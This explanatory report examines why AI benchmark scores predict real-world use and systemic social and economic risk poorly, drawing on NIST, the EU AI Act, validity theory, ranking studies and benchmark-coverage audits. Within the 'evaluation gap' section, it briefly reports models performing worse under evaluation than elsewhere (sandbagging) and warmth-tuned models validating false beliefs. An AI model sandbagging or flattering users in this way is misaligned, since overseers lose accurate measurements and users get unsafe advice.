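# The gap between AI benchmarks and real-world use, and what it means for assessing systemic social and economic risk

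## What benchmarks are and what systemic risk means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models quickly and cheaply. Much of what the public hears about progress in AI is benchmark results, such as the percentage of mathematics problems or programming tasks a new model solved and how it ranks against its rivals. But people also want to know whether AI will eliminate jobs, erode skills or leave hospitals and banks dependent on a few suppliers. These effects come from deployment, the use of an AI system by people or organisations outside a test, and most benchmarks include neither people nor organisations.

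This report covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which companies build into many products. A developer can also set up such a model as an agent, which takes many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor.

### One item, from bug report to ranking

Django is a free toolkit for building websites in the programming language Python. It includes two checks that should allow only letters, digits and a few symbols in usernames. Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the checks also accepted usernames ending in a line break. They compared each name with the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, in which the dollar sign should mark the end of the name, but in Python it also allows a line break there. Grosse proposed replacing the first and last characters of the pattern with `\A` and `\Z`.

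To turn this into a benchmark item, a test builder needs the report, a copy of Django's code from before the repair, and some tests. The model reads the report, finds the right file and edits it. An automated grader, a program that marks a model's answer, then runs the tests on the edited code. Django's own test file, as it appears in Debian's *test_validators.py*, gives an idea of what such tests look like. One of them runs a seven-character password through a check with an eight-character minimum, and passes only if the check reports that the password is too short. A test for the username item would submit a name that ends in a line break and pass only if the name is rejected. Other tests would confirm that ordinary names are still accepted.

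The item scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The score does not take into account whether the new code is readable, or what should happen to people who already have a username with a line break in it. The bug report also contains the repair, so a model that receives the whole report only has to find two lines and copy a change into them. That ability is useful, but much narrower than being able to fix bugs in Django.

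A model's benchmark score is its average over all items. A model that solves 140 of 200 items scores 70%, and a leaderboard places it above every model with 69% or less. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes two things this score can be used to measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on these 200 items, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar items from which they might have come. Generalized accuracy is much less certain. With a score of p on n items, the standard error is roughly √(p(1−p)/n), here about 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. A model with 73% ranks higher, but a new set of similar items could easily reverse the order. When NIST analysed results for 22 models, it found that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized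 accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions.

An average score can also hide how consistent a model is. NIST's models scored roughly 83% on two different tasks, reading small tables and spotting invalid arguments. Across repeated tries at the same question, a model's answers were fairly consistent on the table task but varied more on the argument task. Someone planning to rely on a model would want to know this as well as its average score.

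Even generalized accuracy applies only to questions *similar* to those in the benchmark. Construct validity is the separate question of whether the benchmark's questions measure the quality it is named for.

### Who uses the scores

Developers use benchmarks to decide what to build next. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) observes that benchmarks define what counts as success in the field, and so influence research priorities, investment cycles and system design. It also warns that developers may tune models to leaderboard tests at the expense of performance elsewhere.

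Buyers are a second audience for benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, lists procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who use evaluation reports. It recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, while acknowledging that they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. That seems right, and the same shortages explain why buyers are tempted to rely on leaderboards, since a firm of twenty people can read one in a minute but cannot run its own trial of five models.

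Regulators also rely on benchmark scores. Under the EU's AI Act, a model can fall into the most strictly regulated class because of its "high impact capabilities", and *Article 51*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, includes "indicators and benchmarks" among the means of evaluating those capabilities. A recital to the Act, reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that thresholds and benchmarks "should be strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. This standard is demanding because it requires a test of a model to predict harm in the world.

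There is little guidance on how to use benchmark results to assess systemic risk. Schwartz and colleagues note that benchmarks help set minimum performance thresholds but rarely define what would be adequate for a given policy purpose. The international evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

"Systemic risk", the phrase used in the recital, has two meanings in AI policy. They differ in how closely the risk depends on what a model can do.

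The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, defines systemic risks as those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. Its glossary adds that these risks arise from changes in human behaviour, organisational practices or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities".

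The AI Act ties systemic risk to capabilities. Its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale and have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, describes systemic risks more briefly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. Its examples are models that make chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and loss of control over autonomous models. Bengio and colleagues discuss both dangers but classify weapons under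 malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. Their chapter on systemic risks covers the labour market and human autonomy.

Testers would therefore examine different things depending on which meaning of "systemic risk" they use. If the risk lies in an advanced model's capabilities, it makes sense to test the model before its release. But if the risk lies in widespread use, even an unremarkable model with a billion users could pose a serious one, and testing the model alone would miss it.

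The two meanings overlap. The EU definition mentions reach and society as a whole, and the Commission may consider the number of users when it adds a model to the regulated class. It is hard to say how far the legal term extends; *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible yet uncertain legal category. In this report, "systemic risk" on its own means the risk from widespread use. The legal concept, which also underlies the EU's Code of Practice for model providers, is always labelled as the EU's.

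The most familiar example of a systemic risk is lost work. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of an online labour platform on which, four months after the release of ChatGPT, writing jobs had declined by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. Another example is the loss of skills. They describe a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. Neither change amounts to a social upheaval, but the worry is what would happen if similar changes occurred in many occupations at once.

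Dependence on a few suppliers is different because it need not harm anyone until something breaks. Applications in healthcare, finance and education already rely on a small number of models, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. This is called correlated failure, which means that many systems or users fail in the same way at the same time because they share a cause. Financial instability would be a special case. If many lenders took advice from one model, and that model misjudged a certain kind of borrower, they might all withdraw credit together. This example describes a possible mechanism, not a past event.

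### From a right answer to a changed society

Schwartz and colleagues offer terms for describing the distance between the username item and a credit squeeze. First-order effects are a system's immediate outputs, which can be judged by asking whether an answer is accurate or a text is abusive. Second-order effects are the longer-term outcomes that may follow once people use the system. For example, they may change their habits or stop checking, or their employer may reorganise the work. The paper sometimes adds a third order for broader changes that result from AI's role in society, though its abstract counts social and economic consequences as second-order. The boundary between the second and third orders is blurry, but the more important distinction is between a system's output and everything people go on to do because of it.

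On this account, benchmarks answer first-order questions. To answer the rest, Schwartz and colleagues recommend field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks while researchers observe how they adapt, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail. They argue for these methods in a position paper but do not show that the methods predict social outcomes better than benchmarks do. They also acknowledge that feedback from thousands of people, even when gathered through the methods they propose, does not automatically amount to knowledge about democracy or the economy.

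It helps, then, to break the distance into smaller pieces. Anyone who argues from a benchmark score to a social effect has to take four steps:

1. From the score to the real task. A model that does well on the items also does well on the work that they stand for.
2. From the task to the result when a person uses the system. People get a different result with the model than they would have got without it.
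3. From that result to an organisation's output. The change survives everything else that the organisation has to do.
4. From organisations to society. The changes in many organisations add up to an effect on employment, skills, prices or stability.

The username repair shows how each of these can fail. After Grosse opened the ticket, somebody at Django accepted that the behaviour was a bug, somebody took charge of it, and the project settled on a patch. The benchmark item starts after the behaviour has been accepted as a bug and stops before anyone reviews the code. Bengio and colleagues describe a study that illustrates the same problem, in which an agent's code worked but still needed significant human effort on documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it.

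Results also depend on the person using the model. An engineer may catch the model's mistakes or accept them. Bengio and colleagues report an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Bengio and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's accuracy on its own does not reliably predict how well a person and the model perform together.

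Pass-through is the share of a gain on one task that shows up in final output. It can be small even when the gain on the task is large and real. Suppose that writing code takes up a quarter of the time a company needs to get from an idea to a finished release. A tool that halves coding time then saves one eighth of the total. If finished code has to wait for the one colleague who is allowed to approve it, the tool may save no time at all.

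The last step depends on things that no single firm controls. Bengio and colleagues explain that when workers produce more, employment can grow if demand for the product grows at least as fast, but firms may cut jobs or wages if demand stays the same. The same tool with the same score could have either effect. Correlated failure is another example. Hospitals may each have good reason to choose the most accurate model on the market, but they would then all share its faults, even though the records of any one hospital would look fine.

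These steps apply to optimists and pessimists alike. A high score does not establish that mass unemployment is coming, and a model that scores poorly can still do damage if enough people trust its answers.

### The evaluation gap

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues called the central difficulty an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in real settings. They attribute the gap to benchmarks that are outdated or cover a narrow set of tasks, and to contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers.

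According to their chapter on capabilities, tests often seem to overstate practical usefulness. Their chapter on risk management also includes cases in which the test missed a harm. In one study, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the originals. Tests can also understate what a model can do. In experiments, some models have performed worse under evaluation than in other contexts, a pattern known as sandbagging. Results also depend on the exact prompt and examples, so a failed attempt does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

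The evidence behind the finding dates from before December 2025, so the report's figures for what agents can do describe older systems. The argument about tests still holds, because even a more capable model encounters colleagues, customers and bottlenecks that its benchmark left out. In mid-2026 *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site, said that a consensus was emerging that the gap exists and needs closing promptly. It relied on Bengio and colleagues for its account of the gap and offered no new measurements.

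Bengio and colleagues also see some use for benchmarks. They think tests of real work tasks may not reliably predict changes in employment or wages, but can give some indication of which tasks, occupations and sectors AI is most likely to affect. To measure the actual effects, they recommend collecting data after deployment.

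## Theory: what a benchmark score can support

Using a benchmark score to predict how a model will perform in real work depends on external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions, as well as construct validity. A test can have one kind without the other. A set of school arithmetic problems may measure arithmetic well, but a model that solves all of them could still fail when the same sum appears in the middle of a customer's long complaint. Conversely, a model may score consistently on ten tests of "reasoning" that actually measure how many facts it has memorised.

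Nobody can observe a model's reasoning ability directly, so the evidence for construct validity has to be indirect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that social scientists use. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability correlate, so a model that does well on one mathematics benchmark also tends to do well on others. Discriminant validity means that scores on tests of different abilities correlate less strongly. If scores on a mathematics benchmark correlated as strongly with reading scores as with other mathematics scores, there would be little reason to call the benchmark a measure of mathematics.

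These checks only compare tests with other tests. In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed an approach that is more useful to someone who wants to act on a score. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) explains that, under this approach, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that link a measurement to its interpretation and use. The same benchmark can therefore be valid for one interpretation or use and not for another. For example, a mathematics score might justify the conclusion that a new model solves more school problems than the old one, but not that an accountant can stop checking the model's sums. A later review of 445 benchmarks examined how well their builders support such interpretations.

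External validity can fail even before a method is put to real-world use. *Why External Validity Matters for Machine Learning Evaluation* points out that new methods often fail to perform as expected even on datasets similar to those in the papers that introduced them.

### The museum of everything

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no dataset can measure "general" ability, because every dataset is finite, specific and built in a particular context. The title comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book about a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Raji and colleagues think benchmarks for "language understanding" or "visual understanding" are similarly presented as covering more than they can.

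A finite test can support general conclusions if its items are well sampled. Pollsters can describe millions of voters from a sample of a thousand because they know which population they are sampling and choose respondents by a method that lets them estimate the error. Raji and colleagues show that the builders of "general" benchmarks did not sample this way. The team behind GLUE, a set of language tasks, collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and dropped many for practical reasons such as licensing or complicated formats. The eight or nine tasks that remained all involved classifying sentences or pairs of sentences. ImageNet, the image collection central to advances in computer vision in the 2010s, had a similar problem. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

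NIST's confidence intervals measure uncertainty about performance on similar items. They cannot show how well eight sentence-sorting tasks represent "language understanding", because nobody drew those tasks from a list of everything people do with language, and no such list exists. Companies have drawn broad conclusions from benchmark scores anyway. Raji and colleagues quote Microsoft, which in 2021 called its model's result on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

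"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" also argues that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability. It recommends keeping benchmarks for concrete tasks with a clear context, and using audits, error analysis and other methods to study broader behaviour. Its examples predate ChatGPT, and current models can do far more than classify sentences, but a better model does not make a convenient sample of tasks representative.

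### Proxies, and averages that hide failures

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, restate the problem using 28 deployment cases in education, healthcare, software and law. One recurring failure, which they call "proxy displacement", is treating a convenient measure as if it were the thing people care about. In one of their healthcare cases, a system used patients' cost to insurers as a measure of their need for care, and enrolled too few Black patients. They also cite a finding that code generators with high benchmark scores introduced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. The tests checked whether the code worked, so insecure code could pass.

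Another failure is "distributional concealment", in which an average hides differences between users. A model that gives good advice 80% of the time might do so for everybody, or it might succeed 90% of the time for four fifths of its users and 40% of the time for the rest. Mondal and Bhardwaj add "temporal collapse", in which evaluators mistake good results achieved with AI's help for a lasting ability. A student may finish more exercises with a chatbot than without one, but remember less of them a month later.

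They propose measuring utility instead, meaning the change in what a person can do as a result of using the system. They write it as U = C_after − C_before, where C is a list of indicators such as decision quality, safety and retention. Using people's own abilities before they had AI as the baseline reveals lasting change, while using unassisted work at the same moment reveals only the immediate help. Their invented example is a coding assistant that passes 89% of its benchmark tests but has an overall utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. An organisation that looked only at the pass rate would buy it for everyone.

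The collected cases show that the gap appears in several fields, but not how often, because there is no matching count of deployments in which benchmarks and outcomes agreed. Some of the systems, such as a hospital's sepsis predictor and a risk score for criminal sentencing, are not generative AI. The conceptual argument is stronger than the evidence from the cases. Mondal and Bhardwaj respond to the objection that better benchmarks would solve the problem by arguing that making a benchmark harder cannot make cost a measure of medical need, and that a static test cannot track how a person's skills change. Both points seem right. The problem with averages is easier to fix, because a benchmark can report results separately for each group.

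### The weights inside an average

Averaging over items also treats each type of task as important in proportion to its share of the benchmark. Let s be a model's success rate on one type of task and b the share of benchmark items of that type. The benchmark score is the sum of b × s over all types. In use, each type makes up some other share u of the work, so the success rate people experience is the sum of u × s. If an error on a given type of task causes a loss c, the expected loss per task is the sum of u × c × (1 − s). A plain benchmark average ranks models by this loss only when the mix of tasks in use matches the benchmark and every error causes the same loss.

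Here is an invented example with two models.

| | Coding | Drafting | Advice | Average on the benchmark | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of benchmark items | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Share of real use | 10% | 50% | 40% | | |
| Model A | 95 | 85 | 60 | 88.5 | 76 |
| Model B | 85 | 85 | 80 | 84.5 | 83 |

Model A leads by 4 points on the benchmark, but model B leads by 7 points in use. The test items are sound, and each model does each type of work exactly as well in use as in the test. The order reverses only because requests for advice make up a much larger share of use than of the benchmark.

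The comparison between two models also depends on how much damage each type of error does. In 100 real tasks, model A makes on average 0.5 coding errors, 7.5 drafting errors and 16 advice errors, or 24 in total. Model B makes 1.5, 7.5 and 8, or 17 in total, which is 29% fewer. If an advice error does ten times as much damage as a coding or drafting error, and each of those counts as one unit, A causes 168 units of damage and B causes 89, which is 47% less.

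The relative harm of different errors can also favour A. Choosing B avoids eight advice errors for every extra coding error. If the code controls payments and the advice is about recipes, one coding error could easily do more harm than eight bad suggestions. Raji and colleagues quote a similar point from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who wrote that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding whether to eat a mushroom.

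If one model does at least as well as another on every type of task, it also does at least as well overall, however the types are weighted by use and by the harm errors cause. This is a good reason to publish scores by task type rather than only an average, since buyers could then apply their own weights. The types would need to be fairly narrow, because a type like "advice" covers both recipes and drug doses. Even then, the formula adds up the harm from each error separately, so it leaves out correlated failure, in which many simultaneous errors may do more harm than the same errors spread over a year.

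### Seen questions and practised formats

The example has so far assumed that the scores for each type of task are accurate, but contamination makes them inaccurate. Grosse's bug report about Django usernames is on the public web with its repair, so a model trained on that page could reproduce the repair without working it out. The newsletter article *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* notes that popular training datasets contain solutions to many test problems. Suppose model A had seen some of the coding items and would score only 88 on new ones. With that score, its benchmark average would drop from 88.5 to 84.3, just below B's, even before accounting for how people use the models.

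Developers can also raise a score without the model seeing any test questions, by training it on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but found that it badly distorts comparisons between models. They tested 53 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. With the same amount of training computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. After they gave every model the same additional training on relevant tasks, the newer models' lead shrank to half a point or less and was no longer statistically significant.

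They also reproduced the effect by giving task training to a random half of the older models. That half moved ahead by about 9 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, and further training for all the models removed the lead. Another experiment suggested that memorised questions were not the main cause. On ARC, a science test, newer and older models did equally well when they had to complete a text. When the researchers turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 points, apparently because they had become better at the format.

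The models in this study are now old, but the distinction between contamination and practice still matters because the two need different remedies. Fresh, secret questions protect against contamination but do little about practice, because a model trained on the format keeps that advantage on new questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same distortion on a newer leaderboard whose organisers had taken particular care to prevent contamination. The skill gained through practice can still be real. A model that has trained heavily on short coding problems may be very good at them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it has improved as much at everything else.

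### What rankings can establish

Moritz Hardt, one of the researchers behind that study, accepts most of the case against benchmarks but still defends them. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, explains the phrase. Researchers broke the textbook rule that test data should stay hidden, and posted it online for everyone to compete on, yet the field made real progress. Hardt's explanation is that the rankings held up even though the scores did not.

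The best evidence that model rankings carry over between datasets comes from image recognition. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much bigger ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of messy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. But accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. So researchers could use a benchmark to learn which design was better, but not how often it would be right on other data.

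Hardt does not claim that this stability extends automatically to language models. Their developers train them on different and often undisclosed data, which causes the problem of unequal practice. Leaderboards also combine many tasks into one ranking, so the order of two models can depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average placing in three tests. Model P beats model Q in two of them and Q beats P in the third, so P leads with an average placing of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models are added, which finish behind both in the first two tests but between Q and P in the third. P's average placing becomes 2 and Q's stays at 1.67, so Q takes the lead although neither model has changed.

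Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how much more similar benchmark rankings become when all models are given the same preparation. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared every pair of rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 when there is no relationship. The average was 0.52, so, ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in opposite orders roughly one time in four. Even benchmarks on the same subject often ranked models differently. When each model was first trained on practice material for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or roughly one reversal in eight, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

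This supports using rankings to compare what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which should matter to a company that plans to train a model further on its own documents. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash gets the model as it is, and the agreement for models in that state was only 0.52. None of the models tested had more than 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and most of the benchmarks were multiple choice. It remains uncertain whether equal preparation would improve agreement as much for rankings of today's agents, for which suitable practice material is expensive or does not exist.

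### One scale for many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI has gone further and tried to put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test, including old ones that would score zero on current benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper, and Epoch AI runs the resulting index independently. The method rests on one equation:

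score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is near D. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all known scores at once. Two models with no benchmark in common can then be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark.

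For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the equation accounted for 71% of the variation on average. This is a partial answer to Raji and colleagues, who wrote before anyone had such data on language models. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others, a high score is evidence about tests nobody has run yet, even if no one drew the items from a proper population.

If a single number described models completely, A and B in the worked example could not exist, because the model with the higher C would have the higher expected score on every type of task. The choice of weights would then hardly matter for the ranking. But Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test. Reversals are therefore most likely between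 models that are close in overall capability, which are the ones buyers usually have to choose between.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really one number, and that it is unclear what a score of 3 on their scale means. The index also shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines, which often lack realism, lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and cover only a small part of economically useful work. Test set-ups often differ from the products people use. Epoch AI adds in its public guide to the index that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. This last point suggests that Mondal and Bhardwaj go slightly too far when they call benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of usefulness. A useful model may need to perform well on the *relevant* tasks,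 but it does not need a high general score.

### From a ranking to the size of an effect

The current version of Epoch AI's scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares how a rise from 140 to 150 affects expected scores on two equally difficult benchmarks. The same improvement in the same model raises the expected score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. An economist who wanted to know how much more work the model could do would have no reason to prefer either gain as a measure.

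A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, explains why this problem is so hard to avoid. If test results and mathematical ability tend to rise together, a pupil with a higher score is probably better at mathematics. But to conclude that a pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is 50% better than one who scores 4, the relationship would have to be almost as strict as a physical law. Epoch AI's scale has equal steps only because its equation assumes the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. Other curves can fit the data just as well and would change the spacing between models while leaving their order much the same.

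The spacing also depends on which tests people build. Ho and colleagues found that progress at the frontier nearly doubled in speed around April 2024. According to the forum post, at least part of this may be due to the many new mathematics and coding benchmarks that appeared at about the same time, which separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones. The evidence for this is described in the post as far from conclusive, but the dispute shows that even the pace of progress is hard to read from a scale that changes along with the models.

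The information needed about a model depends on the decision. A clinic that has already decided to buy one of two equally priced models needs only to know which is better at its own kind of work. A clinic deciding whether to buy one at all needs to know the uplift, meaning how much better its staff do with the model than without it. A model can lead every ranking and offer no uplift if the staff were already doing well or if they ignore its suggestions. A labour ministry needs to know more, including how many people will use the model and for how many hours.

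The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk involves both kinds of question. It requires high-impact capabilities, which depend on a comparison with other models, so a sound ranking is direct evidence of whether a model has them. The definition also requires a significant market impact, which a model's position in a ranking cannot establish.

A model that is correctly ranked as better can still cause more total harm if people use it more. In the worked example, model B makes 17 errors per 100 tasks in use and model A makes 24. If people give A a million tasks, it makes 240,000 errors. If they trust B more because it is better and give it two million, it makes 340,000. Whether society is worse off depends on how people would have handled the extra million tasks without B.

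## Audits of what benchmarks contain

In the example of models A and B, the ranking reversed because requests for advice made up 10% of the benchmark but 40% of real use. To find such shares for actual benchmarks, somebody has to sort the items by type. Several groups have done this. They compared the contents of benchmarks with something outside them, such as the jobs people do or the conditions they work in, without scoring any models.

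### Where the questions come from

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those, kept 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

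Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues give the example of writing a database query to answer a question asked in ordinary English, so even this group includes work that might take an analyst a few minutes. About 41% of the benchmarks used at least some invented tasks, such as questions about what the characters in a fictional conversation believe, and 37% used exam-style or similar questions.

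The review also quantifies the sampling problem that Raji and colleagues criticized. Only 17% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks, while 12% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Of the papers reviewed, 53% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 31% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.

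These percentages depend on judgement. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Other readers might have produced somewhat different figures, but the reviewers' errors would have to be very one-sided for "fewer than 10%" to become a majority. A bigger limitation is that the review covers only papers from 2024 or earlier, so it leaves out most of the recent benchmarks for agents.

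Another review, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), covers around 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 that deal mainly with the limitations of benchmarks. It provides a useful catalogue of possible faults and shows that the criticism comes from many academic fields. But it selected publications because they were critical, so it cannot show how common the faults are, and Bean and colleagues' counts are better evidence of that.

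### Matching test items to jobs

Researchers who compare benchmarks with the labour market need a list of what people do at work. Most use O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks and activities. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used the database to study 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks.

Wang and colleagues arranged O*NET as a tree. One branch runs from business and financial operations to accountants, and from there to the task of preparing adjusting journal entries. A second tree contains 41 activities that occur in many jobs, such as getting information. They gave the model GPT-5 the text of a test item and both trees, and asked it to name every branch the item belonged to. The repair of Django's username check would presumably fall under computing and mathematics. They then counted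 the items in each field and compared the counts with how many people work in it and what they earn.

They matched only 10,288 of the 72,342 tasks, because many were near-repeats and each match cost money. For the larger benchmarks, they took items in batches of five until new batches added almost no new branches. One benchmark of 20,020 tasks contributed only 860. Large, repetitive benchmarks therefore count for much less in the results than their size would suggest. This is a sensible way to study variety, but the resulting shares do not describe the full contents of the 43 benchmarks.

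Even after trimming, the items clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management received 1.4% of the items, although the researchers estimate that 88% of its work is digital. Legal work received 0.3%. Benchmarks also concentrated on two activities, getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each activity is weighted by its importance in each job. Very few items involved interacting with other people, though this is part of most occupations. Wang and colleagues think this is largely because benchmark builders prefer tasks they can state in a few sentences and check automatically.

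Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's sorting about 90% of the time, though the paper's main text and appendix give slightly different figures and describe the check differently. According to the appendix, the annotators were graduate students at the researchers' institution who judged the model's answers instead of sorting the items from scratch, which may have made them more likely to agree. Some items also have no single correct category. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could belong to media because of its subject or to computing because it requires programming.

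An error rate of this size has little effect on the large imbalance but could greatly change the small shares. If one in every hundred items placed elsewhere belonged to law, the legal share would more than quadruple, from 0.3% to about 1.3%, though it would still be tiny. The 88% for management is also less reliable than it looks, because a language model produced it by labelling short task descriptions as digital or physical. Work can be digital and still be hard to hand over to an agent, as when a manager settles a dispute by email.

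A match also establishes only that an item concerns the same subject as a piece of work. Wang and colleagues distinguish this relevance from representativeness, which requires the item to have the scope and complexity of the real task. In their sample, 27% of items required only one activity. However, their study excluded ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, which they say already cover many simple subtasks in fields that agent benchmarks neglect.

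### Five prompts per task

A second audit, Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, applied the same method more strictly to 29 benchmarks. It counted an O*NET task as covered only if a language model had matched at least five test prompts to it. The benchmarks covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%, and only 208 of 923 occupations had any covered tasks. Those 208 averaged between four and five covered tasks each, while a typical occupation in O*NET has about 20 tasks.

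Mercor has a commercial interest in finding that existing tests miss most of the economy, because it sells data and evaluation to AI laboratories and other companies, as its chief executive describes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). That does not make the finding false. Mercor calls its estimates provisional and acknowledges their main weakness, which is that any incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look lower than it is.

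The selection rules also tend to understate coverage. Mercor excluded benchmarks that leading models had already mastered, so some tasks may look untested because models passed the tests for them long ago. It also limited the number of benchmarks per job family, which lowers the apparent coverage of software work. The five-prompt rule, in contrast, can overstate coverage. One of O*NET's tasks for lawyers is to prepare, draft and review documents such as wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts. Five prompts about leases could be enough to count the whole task as covered.

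The two audits look quite different when set side by side for the fields that Wang and colleagues single out as digital but neglected.

| Job family | Tasks classed as digital (Wang and colleagues) | Share of agent test items (Wang and colleagues) | Occupations with a covered task (Mercor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 21 of 56 |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 19 of 56 |
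| Legal | 70% | 0.3% | 5 of 7 |

Legal work ranks last by share of test items but first by share of occupations covered, because a few dozen well-spread prompts can reach most of the occupations in a small family. Someone who saw only one of these numbers could easily conclude that law is either well covered or almost ignored. Mercor's more detailed comparison is more informative. Its benchmarks heavily cover the lawyers' tasks that AI seems able to help with, but barely touch the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which AI seems similarly able to help with. More generally, the benchmarks favour occupations with a large total wage bill and neglect smaller, middle-income office jobs.

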